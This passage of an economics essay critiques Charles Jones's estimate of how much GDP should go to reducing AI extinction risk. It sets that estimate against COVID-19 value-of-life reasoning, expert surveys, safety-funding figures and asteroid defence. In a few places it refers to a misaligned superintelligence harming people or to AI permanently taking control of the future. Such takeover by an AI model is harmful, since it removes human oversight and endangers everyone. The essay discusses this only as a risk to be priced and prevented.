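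Jones then uses a VSL of $10 million per expected death. Removing a 1 percent extinction risk (the risk of everyone dying in one event) is therefore worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so people would give up more than a year's output. They could pay gradually, since they would be protecting about 40 years of remaining life. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is about 6 percent of GDP a year, and over ten years it is about 12 percent. Jones puts the range at 5 to 10 percent, to be scaled down if the money removes only part of the risk.

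The calculation gives no weight to people not yet born. It also assumes that companies will develop AI. Jones asked in an earlier paper whether they should.

### What 4 percent of GDP bought

The pandemic comparison is weaker than it looks because the 0.3 percent is roughly the share of Americans who died despite distancing and vaccines. Jones counts 1.3 million deaths, which is closer to 0.4 percent. Calculating what the country paid for safety requires knowing how much risk it removed. Atkeson and Kissler estimate that behavior and vaccines together saved close to 800,000 lives, which implies a reduction of about 0.24 percentage points. That happens to be close to 0.3, but lockdown orders alone could have reduced the risk by far less.

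The 4 percent resulted from lockdown orders, private caution and the illness itself, so nobody chose it as a price, either. In a study with Fernández-Villaverde, Jones found that places that lost more output did not reliably have fewer deaths. He grants that there is "little sense" that the 4 percent was optimal, though he concludes that spending it "made sense".

The two halves of his argument also imply very different amounts. At $10 million per death, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, while 4 percent of GDP is $3,400 per person, about a ninth as much. Perhaps the country should have done much more, or perhaps people value their safety at less than the VSL. GDP may also leave out most of the harm from distancing. Robinson and colleagues value a year of life at $455,484, which makes three weeks worth about $26,000. The gap would therefore close if the average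 American would have given up three weeks of life to avoid the restrictions.

If the pandemic did set a price, a 1 percent risk would justify spending 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13 percent of one year's GDP. Spread over a decade, that is 1.3 percent of GDP a year, compared with 12 percent using the VSL. So the large figures in Jones's paper come from the VSL, and the pandemic is little evidence for them.

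Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised another difference in his conference remarks on the paper, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He points out that COVID-19 caused identifiable deaths and that the cost of responding was well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy.

### Effectiveness, risk and the value of life

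Jones's model handles that last problem with an extra input. People spend on safety until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the added chance of survival helps, which gives

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing extinction risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years of consumption.

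For a cautious estimate, Jones supposes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent, and takes a risk of 1 percent:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The last two factors also appear in Hall, Jones and Klenow's rule for COVID-19, but effectiveness does not, because in 2020 people knew they could avoid infection by staying away from each other. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, and Jones doesn't base his values for effectiveness on evidence about safety research.

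### The 15.8 percent baseline

For his main results, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If a country spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(10s)

The value of life here is less than 180 years of consumption because the danger is ten years away. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have 30 left by then, which reduces the value to 135 years of consumption. Discounting at 1 percent a year reduces it further, to about 120.

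Jones first solves the model approximately:

s ≈ willingness to pay − 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 40%

The willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk is 0.5% × 120, or 60 percent of a year's GDP. The second term lowers the answer because spending is not fully effective.

This answer is much too high, as Jones says, because the approximation understates how quickly the returns to spending fall. Spending 40 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to four years' GDP, which would remove fifteen-sixteenths of the removable risk. By then a further dollar would do only a sixteenth as much good as the first, but under the approximation it would do a third as much. Correcting this lowers the answer to about 21 percent. Also allowing for diminishing marginal utility, which mattered so much for COVID-19, lowers it to Jones's exact result of 15.8 percent of GDP a year. That spending reduces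 the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Jones also works out when a country should spend nothing. In the approximate version, that is when

0.5 × 10 × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, the left side is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, or if only a tenth of the risk were removable instead of half, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The exact formula gives a break-even extinction risk of about 0.24 percent.

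To allow for uncertainty, he ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of it from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent. The VSL ranged from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

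The average is hard to use as advice. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which run matches reality, and the best choice is generally not the average of the budgets that would be best if it knew. The ranges are also Jones's own choices, so the third of runs in which the best budget is zero is not an estimate of the chance that safety spending is wasted.

### Counting ten years of cost

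A more serious problem is that these results fail the test Jones starts from. In his August 2025 slides, Jones describes a baseline in which spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per death, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. The spending isn't worth it on those terms, yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP. That is more than two and a half times the 0.6 years' GDP that, by Jones's calculation, people would pay to remove all the removable risk.

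The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model's estimate of the fall in risk includes spending in all ten years, but its estimate of the cost treats people as if they paid for only one year, because it measures the value of life in single years of consumption. For a ten-year period, the value of life should be about 12 decades of consumption, but the model uses 120.

Correcting this has the same effect on the answer as dividing the extinction risk by ten. The table gives the results with and without the correction. The results for risks of 5 and 10 percent use Jones's formula but are not in his paper.

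| Case | Share of GDP a year, as Jones calculates it | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
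| One future generation counted as well | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Risk of 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the baseline's other inputs, the break-even risk rises from 0.24 percent to about 2.4 percent. The simulations use the same formula, and by a rough calculation the best amount would be zero in about 85 percent of them instead of 33 percent. Jones therefore claims more than the model supports when he repeats, in the abstract of the published chapter, that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

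The corrected answer is zero because the baseline is very pessimistic about what money can do, so it doesn't show that a country should spend nothing. The baseline assumes that about $29 trillion would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and that the first billion dollars would be only slightly more useful than the average billion. In a field as small as AI safety, the first few billion dollars would probably do much more good than that.

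The three-factor rule allows for this because it assumes that each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk, however small the starting budget. Its answer of 1.8 percent makes sense as a share of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, it comes to about 0.18 percent of GDP, or $54 billion, a year. That is far less than 15.8 percent of GDP, but still a very large budget for AI safety.

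A break-even value is more useful here than either version of the model. Jones's slides end with the more modest suggestion that it is "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, on reducing the risk. With 340 million American lives valued at $10 million each, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by at least 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. If the risk is 1 percent, the spending has to remove 0.3 percent of that risk. Many people who work on AI safety would think that achievable, but Jones's baseline implies that $100 billion would remove only about 0.12 percent.

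### A case built from specific programmes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on prevention than governments now undertake. They address people who want governments to prevent extinction for the sake of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject.

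They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take its probability mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. At least five in nine people would die in such an event, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

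Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and judge that these would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the reduction in four steps:

- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 is about 0.055 percentage points for each American.
- For 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected deaths prevented.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
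- If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80 percent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. If each year of life in full health is instead valued at $100,000, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $412 billion, only slightly more than the cost.

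These assumptions about money are mostly cautious. The weakest assumption is that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This restates the claim in a way that is easier to picture, but provides no evidence for it. At their cautious values, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so the estimate wouldn't have to be far wrong for the costs to exceed the benefits.

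Shulman and Thornley's itemized costs total $319.6 billion, of which up to $10 billion, about 3 percent, is for AI safety research and governance. Nearly $300 billion is for defences against pandemics, including vaccines, protective equipment and a national network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens.

COVID-19 directly supports the pandemic part of Shulman and Thornley's argument. Using Cutler and Summers's $16 trillion estimate of the cost of a pandemic, they calculate in a footnote that lowering the yearly chance of another one by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year, so they could pay for themselves even if no pandemic ever killed billions. The margin is thin, but this kind of disaster has already happened, and the paper has no comparable footnote for AI.

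Spending on AI risk has to pass the cost-benefit test on its own, but a small reduction in risk is enough. At Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1 percent per decade, so the money would need to remove around 0.15 percent of that risk.

However, Ord's 10 percent is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. That includes futures in which AI takes control permanently but leaves people alive. Shulman and Thornley treat the whole 10 percent as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths. Losing control of the future might be as bad as dying, but the VSL doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid it, so their estimate of the AI risk is too high for a calculation that uses the VSL.

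### How likely experts think it is

The same ambiguity affects the best-known survey of AI researchers. Jones cites a 2024 study of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. Shulman and Thornley cite an earlier survey with a median of 5 percent for either extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment.

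The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer survey specifically about deaths. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. Their estimates depend heavily on how fast the technology improves.

| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
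|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 estimates gives a risk by the end of 2036 of about 0.4 percent with slow progress and 2.2 percent with rapid progress. Even the higher figure is slightly below the corrected break-even risk of 2.4 percent in Jones's model. That 2.2 percent also includes disasters that would leave up to nine-tenths of people alive, so the same experts' estimates for extinction alone should be lower.

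The median may be the wrong number to use, though. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, so an analyst who gives every expert equal weight should use the mean. A few people who think catastrophe is likely can raise the mean a lot, as they seem to have done in the 2024 survey. The result of a cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend on whether those few are unusually well informed or wrong.

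Lashkari doubts that much can be concluded from the 2024 survey. He lists biases that may affect the answers, including overconfidence, sensitivity to framing and a tendency to give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind. He also quotes critics who say that people already worried about extinction funded and worded the survey. Shulman and Thornley, who are much more sympathetic, acknowledge that small changes in wording altered researchers' answers implausibly in an earlier survey.

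*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection. It argues that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from ours, would harm people, without considering what it would gain by harming or helping them. If some such systems had reason to leave people alone, the risk of death would be smaller than the risk of losing control of AI. Jones's 1 percent is already well below the surveys' medians, which allows for some of this difference.

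### What donors and companies spend now

Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety spending. The best recent figures cover charitable funders but leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists grants that add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, of which $1 billion would come from Coefficient Giving. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

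| Spending | Amount a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable AI safety grants expected in 2026 | $1.8 billion | 0.006% |
| The three-factor rule, spread over ten years | $54 billion | 0.18% |
| Jones's suggestion in his slides | $100 billion | 0.33% |
| US spending on climate change, as Lashkari reports it | $180 billion to $360 billion | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| Jones's baseline | $4.7 trillion | 15.8% |

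At the 2026 rate, donors would give $18 billion over ten years, more than the $10 billion Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. Their package would therefore now add little to AI safety, although their method could justify a much larger sum if researchers could use it well. Jones's $100 billion is more than 50 times what donors expect to give in 2026, and Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that Jones doesn't specify who would spend it.

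Spending on AI is far larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with $376.1 billion in all of 2025, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. Some of that paid for data centers unrelated to AI, but the companies still invest more in a day than most safety funders give in a year. The safety field is small by comparison, though this doesn't show how much more money it could use well.

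Safety research also needs computing power, which AI companies could otherwise use to build stronger models or serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially devotes 50 percent of its computing power to making AI more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. A regulator can move more computing power into safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that time.

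In Gan's scenario, taking this computing power from customers and using much of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting chance is lower. The scenario is based on judgements about risk, and Gan does not present its results as forecasts.

Gan never puts a price on a life, because the model measures both the sacrifice for safety and the limit on that sacrifice in lost services. This avoids the argument over the $10 million VSL and counts something a company would actually have to give up. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control, so multiplying the reduction in risk by the VSL would require a further assumption about how many people would die. If everyone would, a reduction of 11 percentage points would be worth $1.1 million per person at the usual VSL, or about 13 years of GDP per person.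 No population could pay that, but safety in Gan's model requires giving up only about two months of AI services. With risks this high, the choice of VSL hardly affects the case for safety, which depends heavily on whether extra computing power would make AI as much safer as Gan assumes.

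## Checking which corrections carry over from COVID-19 to AI

Critics of the COVID-19 estimates asked how old the victims were, whether people would pay at the usual rate for a large reduction in risk, what would have happened without the policy, and what the policy cost. An analyst who applies the VSL to extinction from AI has to answer the same questions, but several answers change because the catastrophe would kill everyone at once.

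### Victims of every age

Adjusting for age could halve the value of preventing a COVID-19 death, since the average victim lost about 14.5 years of life. The same adjustment would make little difference if AI killed everyone, because the average American would lose about 40 years, roughly the remaining life expectancy of the workers studied to estimate the usual VSL.

Little of the dispute over how to adjust for age remains when Robinson and colleagues' values for each age group are applied to the whole US population instead of to COVID-19 victims. A constant VSLY then gives roughly $10 million per death, up from $4.47 million. Their preferred inverse-U curve gives about $8 million, close to its COVID-19 average of $8.31 million. The remaining gap comes mainly from the curve's low value for people under 25.

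Jones lowers the value of a life by a quarter because the danger is ten years away, and people alive today will have fewer years left by then. He counts only people who are alive now. An analyst who also counted children born in the meantime would not make this deduction, because those children will have replaced many of the old people who die, so the population will still have about 40 years left per person.

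### A larger payment, but not all at once

The correction for the size of the risk becomes much larger. Hall, Jones and Klenow did not apply their COVID-19 rule to extinction, but it is easy to extend. With a 1 percent risk, a year of life worth six years' consumption and 40 years lost per person, the straight-line answer is

0.01 × 6 × 40 = 240% of a year's consumption

and allowing for diminishing marginal utility reduces it to

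1 − 1/(1 + 2.4) = 71%

For COVID-19, the same correction reduced the estimate from 70.5 percent to 41 percent. The linear estimate was 1.7 times too high for COVID-19 and is 3.4 times too high for AI. The chance of dying from AI is only slightly greater than the 0.81 percent Hall and colleagues used for the virus, so most of the difference comes from the extra years each victim would lose. The AI estimate also depends more on the utility curve. A logarithmic curve gives 91 percent and a steeper one gives 58 percent, while the range for COVID-19 was 36 to 51 percent.

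These figures assume that people pay everything in one year. If they paid in equal parts over ten years, they would give up about 19 percent of consumption each year, or 194 percent of a year's consumption in total, which is much closer to the straight line.

The correction also depends on how much risk the money removes, and no actual proposal would remove all of it. Jones's $100 billion would break even by lowering the risk by 0.003 percentage points. For a reduction that small, the straight-line estimate is less than 1 percent too high. The correction therefore matters greatly for claims that a country should spend a tenth of its output on AI safety, but it barely changes the results for budgets that governments might actually consider.

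### Safety work already under way

Lockdown orders prevented fewer deaths than the early estimates implied because many people would have stayed at home anyway. An analyst does not need to subtract the effect of such private caution when estimating the benefits of reducing AI extinction risk, because people cannot avoid extinction by staying at home. But AI developers and governments already do some safety work, so the analyst should value new spending by what it adds to that work.

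Caution during the pandemic also rose and fell with the number of deaths. An AI system that killed everyone at once would leave nobody to react, although smaller accidents might prompt companies or governments to act sooner. Lashkari suggests modelling this as a series of decisions, in which people learn about the danger while deciding how quickly to adopt AI.

Jones defines his 1 percent as the risk with no mitigation. The experts in the surveys he cites presumably assumed that some safety work would go on, so their estimates already allow for it. In his model, new spending produces the first and most useful reductions in risk, but existing work may already have achieved some of them.

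The value of the next dollar depends heavily on how much is already being spent. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times article from 2025, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year. The estimate came from grant databases, so it probably missed most of what companies spend on their own safety teams. Charitable funders alone expect to give $1.8 billion in 2026.

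In Jones's three-factor rule, 1 percent more spending always removes 0.01 percent of the risk. If the existing budget is $100 million a year for ten years, 1 percent more costs $10 million and lowers a 1 percent risk by one in a million. At $10 million per death, that reduction is worth $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans, or $340 per dollar spent. If the existing budget is $1.8 billion a year, the same reduction costs $180 million and returns $19 per dollar. That is still excellent, but an analyst who used the old $100 million figure would overstate the return by a factor of 18.

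### A probability without data

In 2020, tests for past infection soon narrowed the range of plausible death rates. No equivalent test exists for AI, and expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from zero to almost 100 percent.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break that chance into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than people, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the main decisions. p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ is the probability that, if they don't, they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Setting all four to 50 percent gives a 19 percent chance of catastrophe, and setting them all to 10 percent gives 0.19 percent. Moving from "even odds" to "unlikely" on each question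 therefore lowers the value of preventing the catastrophe about a hundredfold. Growiec and Prettner stress that their values are only illustrative.

Jones's presentations show how freely an analyst can choose these inputs. In his July 2025 slides, he multiplied an effectiveness of 0.1 for safety spending by a risk of 0.1 percent and a value of life of 180 years' consumption, to get 1.8 percent. In his August slides, as in the original paper, he got the same result with a risk ten times as large (1 percent) and safety spending one-tenth as effective (0.01).

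Lashkari asks whether governments should be averse to ambiguity, meaning that they should choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. Ambiguity aversion supports a large budget only if there is good reason to think that the money would help even in the worst case. If one plausible possibility is that the risk is high and spending cannot reduce it, then that is the worst case whatever the budget, and the best response to it is to spend nothing.

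### What slowing AI would cost

AI safety may cost much more than researchers' salaries. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from slowing AI down. The economist Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that a drastic slowdown is the only method anyone knows, and that it will not happen because AI is too valuable. His claim that there is only one method is too strong, since researchers are also working on ways to monitor and control AI systems, though nobody knows how well these would work on a superintelligent one.

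Jones seems not to have published a reply to Lashkari, but his August slides list two strategies that his July slides did not. One is to slow down and invest in safety research, and the other is to concentrate on narrow AI, for example in medicine. Either could reduce economic growth, much as lockdown did, and a general slowdown could also delay medical advances.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had already asked how much extinction risk those gains would justify. In his main model, AI raises growth in consumption from 2 to 10 percent a year but brings a one-time chance that everyone dies. On the utility curve from the COVID-19 rule, the future without AI is worth about 325 years of current consumption. With AI and no catastrophe, it is worth about 342. The gamble is worth taking if

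(1 − risk) × 342 > 325

which requires a risk below 4.9 percent. Much faster growth adds so little because, on this curve, extra consumption soon stops mattering. Even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halved the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. The future with AI would then be worth about 458 years of consumption, and a 29 percent chance of extinction would be acceptable in Jones's model. Each person faces a risk of dying either way, so a lower risk from disease can offset a higher risk from AI.

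The 4.9 percent depends heavily on the income elasticity of the VSL. The usual estimates, which Lashkari cites, imply a much flatter utility curve than the one Jones prefers. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in the model at different elasticities. The rows for 1.0 and 1.5 use Jones's method but are not in his paper.

| Income elasticity of the VSL | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
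|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1.2 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 37% |
| 2.2 (Jones's 4.9% case) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3.2 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In this model, the elasticity of 1.0 that US health officials use would justify an 80 percent chance of killing everyone in exchange for faster growth. Few people would accept such a gamble, and Jones finds the results for the flatter curves unappealing. The studies compare people whose incomes differ by modest amounts, so they provide little evidence of how people would value their lives if they became 50 times richer. Extending them that far repeats the mistake of applying a rate of payment derived from risks of 1 in 10,000 to a risk of 1 in 100.

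Jones also compares having AI now with never having it. He acknowledges that waiting might be better if it lowered the risk, but does not calculate the loss from waiting. With his inputs, ten more years without AI, followed by perfectly safe AI that halves the death rate, would be worth about 431 years of consumption. That is 5.8 percent less than the 458 years from having safe AI immediately. A ten-year delay that removed the whole risk would therefore be worthwhile if the risk was above 5.8 percent, or above 1.6 percent if AI brought only faster growth. These thresholds are far below the 29 percent and 4.9 percent above which never having AI would be better in his model.

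These figures are probably still too high, because Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI, and the baseline should include ordinary medical progress. Halving a death rate of 1 percent would save 1.7 million American lives a year, as many as Greenstone and Nigam expected distancing to save. Most of the people who died during a delay would be old, so the value placed on an old person's remaining years would affect the cost of slowing AI, even though it hardly affects the value of preventing extinction.

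### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question as Jones and get a much stricter answer. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and a planner acting for everyone discounts the future at 3 percent a year. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent (one passage mistakenly gives 0.0028 percent). If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would go ahead with it only if extinction was at least 196 years away.

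The difference arises mainly because Growiec and Prettner base the value of life on the assumption that a year at bare subsistence is worth nothing, rather than on the VSL. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which is roughly the ratio of US consumption in dollars to a subsistence level of one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption instead of six, or some $24 million at current US levels. With the value set to six, the acceptable risk in the same model is about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what people with an ordinary VSL would choose.

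Their estimates of willingness to pay are less extreme in this respect, because they use a logarithmic curve on which a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. By the same formula, avoiding a 1 percent chance would be worth 19 percent of consumption a year.

But these payments come out of an economy growing at 30 percent a year. After ten years, consumption would be about 20 times its present level, and giving up 87.5 percent would still leave people with 2.5 times what they have today. The results support the view that protecting such a future would be worth a lot, but they don't mean that people would give up 87.5 percent of what they consume now.

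### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

Jones values extinction by adding up the value of each person's life. Chevalier and Lashkari both question whether society values it that way. In his 2023 paper, Jones acknowledged that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. He added that many people think the two are different, and that this could justify more caution.

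Growiec and Prettner offer one reason to think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, which is that it leaves no children behind. They cite evolutionary research suggesting that a species should be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone at once than to an equal risk that strikes people separately. Most people also care what happens to their families and their country after they die, but the usual VSL measures only what they would pay for their own safety.

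Chevalier points out that not all philosophers think extinction is bad, and that the public might regard it as less costly than the sum of individual deaths. But for someone who counts only people alive today, the sum seems a reasonable minimum, because each person loses at least as much by dying when everyone else dies too.

Analysts must also decide whose attitude to risk should count. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and company executives will decide for everyone, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble. In Jones's table of acceptable risks, a nearly logarithmic utility curve raises the limit from 4.9 to 35 percent, and he wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs have such preferences.

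### Paying for everyone's safety

People who stayed at home in 2020 mainly protected themselves, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. Chevalier argues that AI safety is different because a country that prevents extinction protects the whole world. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay.

This doesn't undermine Jones's calculation, which counts only American lives, but it means the United States would spend too little from the world's point of view even if it followed his advice. The country has about 4 percent of the world's people and a quarter of its output. If the VSL is proportional to income, a national calculation leaves out about three-quarters of the benefit.

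A more serious difficulty, as Chevalier notes, is that poorer countries might respond to American restraint by taking more risks. In a simpler version of Jones's 2023 model, continuing with AI is worthwhile as long as the yearly growth it brings, divided by the yearly risk of extinction, is greater than the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 2 percent, the ratio is 5. Americans value a year of life at six times their consumption, so they should stop. On the utility curve behind Jones's 4.9 percent result, people who consume half as much value a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, so they should continue. If they did, the United States would give up growth without removing most of the danger.

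### The price of a life in asteroid defence

Chevalier also looked at what the United States actually pays to avoid extinction. Her example is asteroid defence, which protects every country and which she values in these steps:

- An asteroid that could cause civilisation to collapse hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years.
- One that could destroy a city hits about once in 20,000 years. The United States covers 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so such an asteroid would hit it about once in a million years.
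- Together, these give a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year.
- She guesses that NASA's programme has halved the risk. The programme included a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Over ten years, the reduction is 1.2 in 100,000.
- For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 expected deaths prevented. At a generous estimate of $3 billion, the programme cost about $0.75 million for each.

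This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes from Jones as the value of a life ten years from now. But she counts an asteroid that hits one American city as if it killed everyone in the country. Leaving out the city strikes, which would add few deaths to the total, raises the figure to about $1.2 million. It would be higher still if some Americans survived the collapse of civilisation.

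She also describes the reduction in risk as permanent but counts only ten years of it. Counting all later years, discounted at 3 percent, lowers the $1.2 million to about $0.4 million. Adding continued spending of $300 million a year, about the 2025 budget, raises it to $1.6 million. All these figures are well below the usual VSL, so her conclusion that the country spends little on asteroid defence still holds.

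But a low cost per life saved doesn't necessarily mean people put a low value on life. A cheap vaccine may save lives for a few hundred dollars each, and nobody concludes that a life is worth only that much. To infer a low value, an analyst has to show that the country could have bought more safety at a similar price and chose not to. Chevalier assumes this by supposing that each extra dollar would have done as much good as the last.

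There is some evidence that it did pass up the chance. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. However, an older post on Marginal Revolution cites a National Academy of Sciences report that NASA was already close to tracking 90 percent of objects at least a kilometre across, the ones that could cause global destruction. A fairly cheap search may therefore have dealt with much of the extinction risk before the later spending began.

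Chevalier gives two possible explanations for the low spending. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may be bad at judging very small probabilities. She cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority and only 9 percent thought NASA should not work on it. This result counts against the first explanation, although the survey did not ask people to pay anything.

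The sums are also too small to be strong evidence. If we leave out the city strikes, ten years of protection would be worth about $54 per person at $7.5 million per life, and the country spent about $9 per person. The difference is about $4.50 per person a year, which few voters would notice.

Pandemics are a better test because people clearly care about dying of disease. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP once COVID-19 had arrived, yet Shulman and Thornley argue that governments still spend far too little on preventing the next pandemic. Marginal Revolution similarly compares asteroids with air crashes, which carry about the same lifetime risk of death but receive very different amounts of money. Spending therefore seems to depend more on how vivid a danger is than on how many people it would kill.

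The asteroid budget may still be a better guide than the VSL to what governments will do about AI. Chevalier notes that voters can hardly tell whether politicians are spending enough on a risk when its probability is a matter of opinion. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budget but cut it for AI risk.

Even at $0.75 million per life, some large AI safety budgets would pass a cost-benefit test. Spending $100 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, which is 4 percent of a 1 percent risk. At the usual VSL, eliminating 0.3 percent of that risk would be enough.
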